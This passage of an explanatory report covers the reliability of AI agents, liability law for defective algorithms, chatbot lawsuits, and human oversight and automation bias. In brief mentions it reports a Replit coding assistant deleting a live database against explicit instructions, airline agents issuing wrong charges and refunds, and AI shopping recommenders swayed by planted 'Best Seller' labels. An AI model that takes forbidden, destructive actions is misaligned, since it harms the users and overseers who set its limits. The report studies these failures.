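The 37% figure is a useful warning about long tasks, but it is a poor forecast for any particular agent because it depends heavily on both assumptions. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, the effective error rate per step falls to 0.5%, and it finishes 61% of tasks. If it repairs nine in ten, it finishes 90%. A simple check after each step can therefore help more than a somewhat better model. Errors may also cluster in particular tasks. In the extreme case, an agent fails at every step of one task in a hundred and makes no mistakes in the others. It still gets 99% of steps right, but it completes 99% of tasks.

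Measuring whole tasks avoids these assumptions but doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again. For example, two agents might each succeed in 60% of attempts. Agent A always succeeds at 60% of the tasks and always fails at the rest, while Agent B has a 60% chance at every task. Given five attempts at a task, B succeeds at least once 99% of the time but all five times only 8% of the time. A manager can give A the tasks it handles well, but B might fail at a task it has done correctly before.

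Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by running each task several times and averaging the score

C = (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 1. Agent B, if it succeeds in three runs out of five on every task, scores 0.04.

### What tests of recent agents found

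Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University applied this score and eleven others to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires web browsing and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. Each model attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set its adjustable randomness to zero, so the remaining variation had other causes, such as rounding errors and server load.

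They also changed the conditions. They reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning, made software tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered the format of data. For each kind of change they calculated

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions

with a maximum of 1. An agent that completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% after rewording scores 0.75.

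Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the 24 months. Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Even the newest models often failed when repeating a task they had just done correctly, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did noticeably worse when an instruction was reworded. That is worrying for a model used in customer service, because customers phrase the same request in different ways.

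Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, or how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. A user of a model with good calibration but poor discrimination can estimate roughly how many of its answers are wrong, but not which ones.

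There are reasons for caution about these results. There were only 26 airline tasks, so a single task changes a model's accuracy by almost four percentage points. Each test used one set of supporting software, and other software might produce different results. Stronger models have also come out since mid-2026. The consistency score must approach 1 as accuracy approaches 100%, because an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. Further gains in accuracy would therefore eventually remove much of the inconsistency, though the tests found little sign of this so far.

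Tests can also contain defects. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers in the answer key. An agent that solves such a task correctly and reports high confidence is marked wrong, so it looks overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues left out the faulty tasks, measured calibration improved for almost every agent.

None of these scores reflects how much damage a failure does. A success rate counts a deleted database and a badly formatted date as one failure each. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures by agents are typically harmless, but a few are catastrophic. In 2025, for example, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it.

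Rabanser and colleagues therefore calculate a separate safety score:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity)

The researchers give a minor violation a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. A dangerous agent can still score well. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, and so does one that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks (1 − 0.01 × 1). The first might annoy customers, while the second might expose their personal data once in every hundred tasks. The researchers also report frequency and severity separately, and they keep safety out of the overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere cannot offset poor safety. In the airline tests, recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

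Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable if it acted alone. Standards for acting alone can be very strict. In aviation, for example, the US regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

### Xu Meng's argument about inborn defects

If even the best models have such faults, it may be unfair to blame anyone for them. Xu, a doctoral student in philosophy at Wuhan University, argues that critics of algorithms often demand the impossible, because machine learning has three inherent defects: it depends on data, is biased and is opaque. Xu calls these defects "pre-ethical", meaning they are neutral in themselves and only the consequences of using the technology are a matter for ethics. Xu therefore thinks people should discuss them as technical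 questions before passing moral judgement.

Xu's argument rests on how machine learning works. A model learns from data, so its quality depends on how much data it has, how good the data are, and how closely they resemble the cases it will be used on. It must also give some features more weight than others, because it cannot predict anything without assumptions. Xu counts this weighting as bias. A large neural network also makes its predictions through so many layers of calculation that even its developers cannot trace the reasons for a result. Xu concludes that ethical rules cannot make such a technology ideal, and that reducing the harm is more practical.

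Xu is right that moral pressure cannot produce a model without assumptions, but this does not make any particular bias unavoidable. A fraud detector must give weight to something, but that could be forged receipts rather than the claimant's district. Xu accepts that designers can add biases of their own. Xu's argument about opacity has a similar gap, because it lists trade secrecy among the ethically neutral causes even though a company chooses what to keep secret. Xu also notes that some researchers now build models to be interpretable from the start, which suggests that opacity is also a choice for some tasks.

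Even when nobody can remove a defect, somebody still decides whether to use the system, where to use it and who will bear the risk. Deploying a system with a known defect is an ethical decision, whatever caused the defect and whether or not the company is legally liable. New York kept its chatbot online after the press reported its illegal advice. Waymo knew by June 2026 that its cars could enter closed work zones, and it later resumed freeway rides. It may have had good reason to trust its corrections, but it could have kept trained specialists behind the wheel on freeways for longer, as it does in its current tests there.

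As a remedy, Xu favours Scott Robbins's idea of "envelopment", which means restricting a system to places, inputs and outputs where its defects can do little damage. California did something similar when it barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep driving on city streets. Setting these limits requires judging how much risk is acceptable and for whom, so ethical questions arise before the system has caused any harm.

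That judgement can still favour deployment. If Waymo's figures are right, human drivers have about three more injury crashes per million miles on city streets than its cars do. Removing the cars from those streets would then also lead to injuries, and whoever ordered it would be responsible for that decision too.

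## Law on defective algorithms: safety duties and product liability

A legislature can deal with defective algorithms before or after they injure someone. Safety duties require a company to test a system and check its data before release. Product liability requires the company to compensate people its defective product has injured. Safety duties can prevent injuries, but officials have to write them before they know how a system will fail. Courts rule after an injury, when they can see what went wrong, and the risk of having to pay damages gives companies a reason to look for defects that no official anticipated. The EU uses both methods, while China relies more on safety duties and the United States more on lawsuits.

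### The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts systems mainly by use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes the heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or if its purpose is on a list that includes biometrics, education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement. The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. General-purpose models have their own rules, and few duties or none apply to most other software.

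The high-risk list includes software that assigns work to people based on their behaviour, so a dispatch system like Meituan's could be high-risk in Europe. It omits the detection of fraudulent insurance claims, so a private insurer could use a detector that wrongly flags 49,500 honest customers without having any of these duties. It also omits social media feeds, which the Digital Services Act covers. Driverless cars come under EU vehicle law instead.

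Article 9 requires the developer of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The developer must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them through better design where possible. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. How much this testing helps depends on whether the tests can reveal faults. CrowdStrike, for example, tested its faulty update with rules that could not reveal the fault.

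Article 10 requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and it requires developers to look for biases. A sample like the one behind Static-99, whose Native American offenders came from a high-risk group, would be hard to defend under this article. Checking for bias often requires data on ethnicity or health, which privacy law restricts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that amendments this year extended the legal basis for using personal data for these checks.

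Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions. If the system keeps learning after release, they must also guard against feedback loops, such as a delivery app setting shorter deadlines because earlier riders broke traffic laws to save time. A separate article requires human oversight.

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but sets no minimum. A single number would make little sense, since software that never flags fraud can be right 99% of the time when fraud is rare. But the meaning of "appropriate" is left largely to technical standards and to developers, who assess their own compliance for most uses on the list.

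None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the standards were not ready, and the EU postponed them in a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, it took effect on July 27. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists the new dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2026 | New bans, and the marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2, 2026 |
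| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems on the list of uses |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes one of the new bans, on "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people.

The delay may have lasting effects. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in late 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years by making no significant design changes, even if such changes would make the tool safer.

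### China's review and testing duties

China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms cover news feeds, search results and dispatch software alike, with no separate high-risk class. Companies must set up internal procedures for reviewing their algorithms, assessing ethical problems and responding to security incidents. They must regularly check their models, data and results. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its operator must file details of the algorithm with the internet regulator within ten working days of launch and carry out a security assessment.

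These rules set no pass mark, but the 2025 national standard on generative AI does. Testers ask a model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The test mainly measures whether content is permissible. Only two of the standard's 31 risks concern inaccurate or unreliable answers, so a pass is weak evidence that a model gives correct advice.

### Compensation under the EU's Product Liability Directive

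The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. According to its preamble, this includes software on a device and software used over the internet, but not information, such as the text of an e-book. A manufacturer must pay for the damage a defect causes even if it took reasonable care. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

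The directive covers products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the old 1985 directive covered products only up to December 8. A product launched on the 9th would have fallen under neither, so the EU published a correction in May 2026.

Member states have until the same day to write the directive into national law. A person normally cannot sue a company under a directive alone, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older law. States may not make their rules stricter or more lenient than the directive, except where it gives them a choice. National law determines whether victims can recover non-material losses such as pain. States may also hold manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, although the directive normally excuses these.

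A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and any ability to keep learning after release.

The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, so it would not cover a business database like the one that Replit's assistant deleted. It also doesn't cover docked pay, a refused loan or an unfair price. Many of the harms algorithms cause are of this kind, and the victims need other laws.

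Suppose a courier in Lyon breaks a leg because a delivery app has sent her against the traffic. The platform wrote the app for its own use, which is enough to make it a manufacturer. She can't inspect the software, but if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the platform to disclose what it knows. The court will presume a defect if

- the platform fails to disclose the evidence,
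- the app breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the injury during normal or foreseeable use.

If the courier proves a defect and her injury is typical of such a defect, the court will presume that the defect caused the injury. If the software's complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that it is likely for the court to presume it. The platform can rebut any of these presumptions.

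The presumption about safety rules connects the directive to the AI Act. If a developer neglects the data or testing of a high-risk system, a person injured by the system may not have to prove that it was defective. But the duties for listed uses start almost a year after the directive does, so victims can't rely on the presumption in those cases at first.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability if the defect arose after they released the product. They cannot use this defence if the defect was caused by software under their control, including a missing safety update. A company that could have sent its cars a software fix for driving on flooded roads, but did not, would remain liable. If a hacker exploits a defect, the manufacturer still owes full compensation, though a court may reduce this if the victim was also at fault.

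Xu's argument about inborn defects would not help a manufacturer much. The directive excuses defects that scientists could not have discovered, but developers know that learned models can be biased or opaque, so these defects are discoverable even when developers can't remove them.

### US tests for a design defect

American product liability law comes mostly from judges and differs between states. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for extending this law to social media, sets out California's two tests. Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the *risk-benefit test*, often called risk-utility elsewhere, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, considering whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. In many states the plaintiff has to prove that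 a safer design existed, but in California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

A simplified version of the risk-benefit test treats a design as defective if

C < (p₀ − p₁) × L × N

where C is the full cost of the safer design, including any loss of usefulness. N is the number of users, L is the average loss from an injury, and p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of injury under the present and the safer design.

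For example, young users and their parents are suing Instagram's owner, Meta, and other social media companies in a large group of federal cases. In November 2023, the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarized their allegations in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. They allege that Instagram may hold back notifications until a post has several likes, so that the user who posted it gets a stronger reward. A safer design might send notifications at fixed times that the user chooses.

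Under the consumer-expectations test, a jury would consider what ordinary teenagers and parents expect. The plaintiffs say neither group expects an app to be addictive when children use it as intended. Meta could reply that everyone knows such apps are hard to stop using. But that reply is weaker for delayed notifications, because users can't see the delay. The test is also hard to apply to such hidden features, because few people have any expectations about how an app should time its messages.

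The risk-benefit test needs numbers, and these are invented. Suppose a million teenagers use the app, delayed notifications give 0.1% of them a sleep disorder, and each case costs $5,000. If fixed times would cut the rate to 0.06%, they would prevent

(0.001 − 0.0006) × $5,000 × 1,000,000 = $2 million

in losses. If the change costs $500,000 in engineering and inconvenience, the present design is defective. But suppose teenagers would also open the app less often, and Meta would lose $3 million in advertising. If that counts as a cost, the present design passes. There is a good argument for leaving it out, because some of that income comes from the compulsive use that causes the injuries.

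Juries rarely make such calculations, and the two probabilities would be very hard to estimate. Even if the design failed the test, each plaintiff would have to show that the design caused their own injury. A teenager who slept badly before joining Instagram might not be able to prove this.

### Is an app a product?

No jury in California's separate group of state court social media cases has applied either test to Instagram. In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles ruled that social media platforms are not "products" (California state court, 2023). She thought product liability belonged to a different era and let the plaintiffs sue for negligence instead. Negligence concerns whether the company took reasonable care rather than the condition of the product, so internal documents about known dangers become especially important.

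The federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, rejected both sides' "all or nothing" approach a month later and examined the platforms feature by feature. She found some features similar enough to physical goods to count as products. In a case about drug sales on Snapchat, another California judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy". SCOCAblog agrees, because companies design an app once and distribute it to millions of strangers, much as they would a toaster.

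Kuhl objected that people use social media in too many different ways for the product tests to work. This is a fair point about a whole platform, but a weaker one about a single feature that works the same way for everyone. Judging each feature separately also makes it easier to identify a safer design. Lawyers for a Florida teenager have since asked Kuhl to allow a strict product liability claim, as Daily Journal's *Social media plaintiff's counsel make 2nd try at strict liability claim* reports.

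### Verdicts and settlements over addictive design

K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube and Instagram compulsively since childhood, brought the first of the Los Angeles cases to reach a jury. On March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in designing their platforms and in failing to warn of the dangers. Ten jurors sided with her on every question and two with the companies, according to Good Morning America. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reported that she won $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. In a separate New Mexico case, Meta lost a $375 million verdict under consumer protection law.

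In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the K.G.M. verdict or order a new trial. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported Meta's appeal on July 10, and Twin Cities News Talk's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported YouTube's days later.

The next Los Angeles case, which two plaintiffs had brought against Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled before trial. Meta settled during jury selection, which started on October 28, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that Snap then settled with both plaintiffs. Social media companies had also agreed to pay $27 million to settle the first federal test case from a school district, according to Bloomberg's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026).

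Settlements compensate plaintiffs but leave the legal questions open. K.G.M.'s $6 million award is trivial for companies of this size, but Reuters' *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids* (2026) reports thousands of similar lawsuits in California's state courts alone. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won as much, the total would be $12 billion, so the appeals matter far more than the original award.

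### The companies' argument that design is speech

Meta and Google argue that these lawsuits target speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restrictions, including court-awarded damages. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a platform is not treated as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. On the companies' view, an endless feed is a way of publishing, and users would not become addicted to it without the content it shows.

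Kuhl accepts that plaintiffs can't sue a platform for hosting harmful posts. But she reasoned in 2023 that a company can be liable for its own conduct, even if the harm would not have happened without users' posts. She cited a California radio station that offered prizes to listeners who raced across the city to find its disc jockey. A teenager in the race forced another motorist off the road, killing him, and the station was liable even though it had caused the race through speech. By contrast, a family could not sue over song lyrics that had allegedly led to a suicide, because their complaint was about the song itself.

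At the K.G.M. trial, Kuhl repeatedly told jurors not to consider content (Insurance Journal, 2026). She later found substantial evidence that Meta's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*.

Gonzalez Rogers gave the companies more protection. She let claims proceed over weak age checks, poor parental controls and obstacles to deleting an account. But she held that Section 230 barred design claims over endless feeds, engagement-based ranking and the timing of notifications about other users' posts. A jury in her court could not decide whether Instagram's delayed notifications were a design defect.

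Kuhl's approach is more convincing for notifications than for ranking algorithms. A notification at two in the morning can wake a child whatever its content, so a court can judge its timing without judging any speech. A ranking algorithm is harder to separate from content because its purpose is to choose what people see. Telling a company to rank posts differently is close to telling a newspaper what to put on its front page, although newspapers don't tailor the front page to each reader to keep them reading.

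### Lawsuits over chatbots

A chatbot's words come from the company's own software, so the company has a harder time blaming other users under Section 230. The design is also harder to separate from the speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had been talking to one of its chatbots, which imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company compared its chatbots to video-game characters, which the First Amendment protects, and argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote.

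On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2025) notes that Google could also be liable as a component maker because it allegedly helped build the underlying models into the app. Conway allowed Character Technologies to invoke its users' First Amendment rights, but she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

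In its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE objects that Conway gave the constitutional question only a cursory analysis and that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The objection has some force, because people read a chatbot's words for their meaning, and a right to receive information would be worth little if it depended on how the text was produced. Even full protection for the words would not necessarily defeat every claim, since a parent could still argue that the app should have checked a child's age. The case settled before a higher court could rule on these questions.

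OpenAI faces similar claims from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. A California court has grouped the case with others as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. According to National Law Review, OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service", which would defeat the product claims if the court agreed. A bill in the US Senate, the AI LEAD Act, would settle that point by applying product liability to AI systems.

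OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI blames his misuse of the service.

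Earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to whether the chatbot made a difference, but they don't excuse a design that makes a vulnerable person's condition worse. Misuse is a stronger defence when a company could not have foreseen it. Teenagers in distress predictably confide in a chatbot that is always available, so a jury could reasonably expect OpenAI to have designed for them. The 100 referrals are evidence that it did so to some extent, but also that the software detected the danger many times. The jury would have to decide whether a safer design would have ended the conversation or alerted someone.

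## Human decisional control: when people stop deciding

Product liability depends on a defect, but people can also lose control over decisions made with software that works as intended. *Formal authority*, the right to approve, change or stop a decision, becomes *real control* only with

- *information* about the case and how the system reached its result,
- *competence* to judge whether the result is right,
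- *time* to make that judgement,
- *power* to override the result, and
- *no penalty* for using that power.

### A clerk, a driver and a shopper

Suppose a bank clerk has to review 400 loan applications in an eight-hour day, and software has already scored each one. She has 72 seconds per application. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, she can read only 48 of them, so she accepts every score. She may have the skill and the power to override the software, but she doesn't have the time. Giving her fewer files would help more than giving her a better interface. If her manager also counts every override as a mistake, reducing her workload might not be enough.

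A driver who supervises a self-steering car can usually drive well and can take the wheel without penalty, but may not have time to react. At 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres per second, so if the driver needs four seconds to look up, understand the danger and act, the car travels 120 metres in that time. The driver also gets little warning that the software is about to fail, and hours of uneventful driving make it hard to keep watching.

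A shopper who tells an AI agent to buy running shoes has given up the choice on purpose. She can keep real control by setting a price limit, looking at the alternatives and confirming the order. But if she sees only the pair the agent picked, she can't compare it with the ones the agent rejected. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that adding labels such as "#1 Best Seller" and urgent discount offers to product listings easily swayed AI recommenders.

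*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions for a human overseer. A person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* monitors the system and steps in when necessary, and a person *over the loop* sets goals and reviews overall results. The driver is on the loop, and the shopper may be over it. The clerk is in the loop and approves each decision, but may have the least control of the three.

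The same work gives two conditions for real oversight. *Tracking* means the system responds to the human's reasons. An agent fails this condition if it picks shoes because of a seller's label when the shopper wanted durable ones. *Tracing* means someone can trace the system's behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. The clerk who signed every loan does not meet this condition, because she did not understand the decisions.

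### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence should raise doubts. Early research on it came from aviation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, who found that people on simulated flights cross-checked less when they had an automated aid. It also cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool but later drifted back to their old habits. The bias can fade, though judges who ignore a tool may also reject good advice.

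Bengio and colleagues distinguish between following a system's wrong advice and overlooking a problem the system did not flag. Recent medical experiments have found both. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

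In a smaller study, ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. Both studies contained far more AI errors than a hospital would normally see, and no patient's care depended on the answers, so they are good evidence that AI errors can mislead doctors but not of how often this happens.

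Training may not be enough to stop people from relying on bad advice. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately flawed advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received its normal advice. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial could not measure whether it helped. The problem isn't limited to advice from machines. In another experiment, the same wrong advice did similar damage when doctors thought it came from a human expert.

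Some evidence also suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and no sign of it in four. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the outcome and earned more by finishing quickly. The bias was much weaker in the three of the nine that tested experts on realistic tasks.

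### Effort, opacity and incentives

Disagreeing with a system usually takes more work than agreeing with it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 people recruited online. Participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. Half the participants only had to mark errors, while the other half also had to correct them.

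Participants who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. Their overall accuracy was still slightly higher (68% compared with 66%) because they also rejected fewer correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, but it was only £0.75. Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

Participants caught 82% of simple errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A reviewer who catches obvious mistakes may therefore wrongly appear able to catch the others.

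Opacity makes checking even harder. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not calculate its overall error rate. Only the hospital or the supplier could have collected the data needed to do so.

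Explanations are a common remedy, but many are approximations that a second program produces after the prediction. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping a doctor tell right answers from wrong ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to an algorithm more when its answer is hard to check.

Incentives can also favour agreeing with the software. A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. If a hospital asks for written reasons only when doctors disagree with the software, agreeing is less work and attracts less attention. Asking for reasons in both cases would remove some of the pressure to agree, but would add paperwork.

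### Recruiters and biased recommendations

Employers often promise that a person will review the software's choices. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested that safeguard by asking 528 people to pick three of five job applicants to interview. Four applicants were equally qualified men, two of them white and the other two both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and included to hide the study's purpose.

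According to University of Washington (2025), participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI recommended applicants of only one race, participants followed it about 90% of the time. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations. The participants were not professional recruiters, and the researchers simulated the AI. Because the main candidates were equally qualified, each recommendation looked reasonable by itself, and a reviewer would have had to notice the pattern across many choices to detect the bias.

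Professionals behaved differently but did not prevent discrimination either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan, and their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed. Some had no AI, some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans, and some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality.

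The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that the generic one could lead them to discriminate. They tended to favour women without AI but favoured men when using the generic AI. But even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI.

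These professionals therefore trusted the AI too much in one respect and too little in another. In follow-up interviews, they said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Without this feedback, recruiters can't learn which of their overrides were mistakes.

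### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

People who rely on a system may also become worse at working without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then had it on for some days and off for others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

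Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men, but adjusting for age and sex did not eliminate the drop. Doctors were not randomly assigned to use or avoid AI, so some other change over those months could explain it. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

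A later Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
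|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. The trial neither confirmed a loss of skill nor found a lasting benefit from practising with AI.

The two studies measured different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. The Norwegian trial excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, which the Polish doctors might have been missing. Three of the seven inexperienced Norwegian doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The Polish doctors, who still had AI on other days, may also have paid less attention on days without it, while the Norwegians knew it was gone. That would be a problem of vigilance rather than lost skill, and it might disappear quickly. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weak.

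### How a reviewer can add errors

Human review can make a system's results worse even if the reviewer catches many mistakes. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 300 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong decisions and wrongly reverses 2% of the right ones:

- errors left uncorrected: 300 × 0.6 = 180
- new errors: 9,700 × 0.02 = 194
- errors after review: 180 + 194 = 374

The reviewer fixes 120 mistakes but adds 194, because there are so many more right decisions to get wrong. Beck and colleagues call these two failures *undercorrection* and *overcorrection*. If e is the system's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer corrects and r the share of right decisions the reviewer reverses, review reduces errors only when

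c × e > r × (1 − e)

If a reviewer corrects 40% of a system's wrong decisions and wrongly reverses 2% of its right ones, review reduces errors only when the system's error rate is above about 4.8%. A more accurate system therefore needs a more careful reviewer. At an error rate of 3%, the reviewer would have to wrongly reverse fewer than about 1.2% of right decisions to avoid adding errors.

A bank or agency could instead send the reviewer only doubtful cases. Suppose it sends 1,000 decisions that contain 200 of the 300 errors. The same reviewer would correct 80 errors and add 16, leaving 236 in total. This depends on whether the bank or agency can tell which cases are doubtful, and nobody would review the other 9,000 decisions, which contain 100 errors.

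As with agents' failures, the severity of errors matters as well as their number. If the 120 corrected decisions had wrongly cut off people's income and the 194 new errors were small overpayments, full review might still be worthwhile. Full review would be harder to defend if the new errors also cut off people's income.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to demand money from current and former welfare recipients. According to Information Age, software compared tax office data with the income recipients had reported every fortnight. The scheme spread a person's total earnings evenly over the year and treated differences from the fortnightly reports as signs of overpayment.

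Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stopped working and received benefits for the next 13. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. The division is correct, but the average doesn't show when she earned the money.

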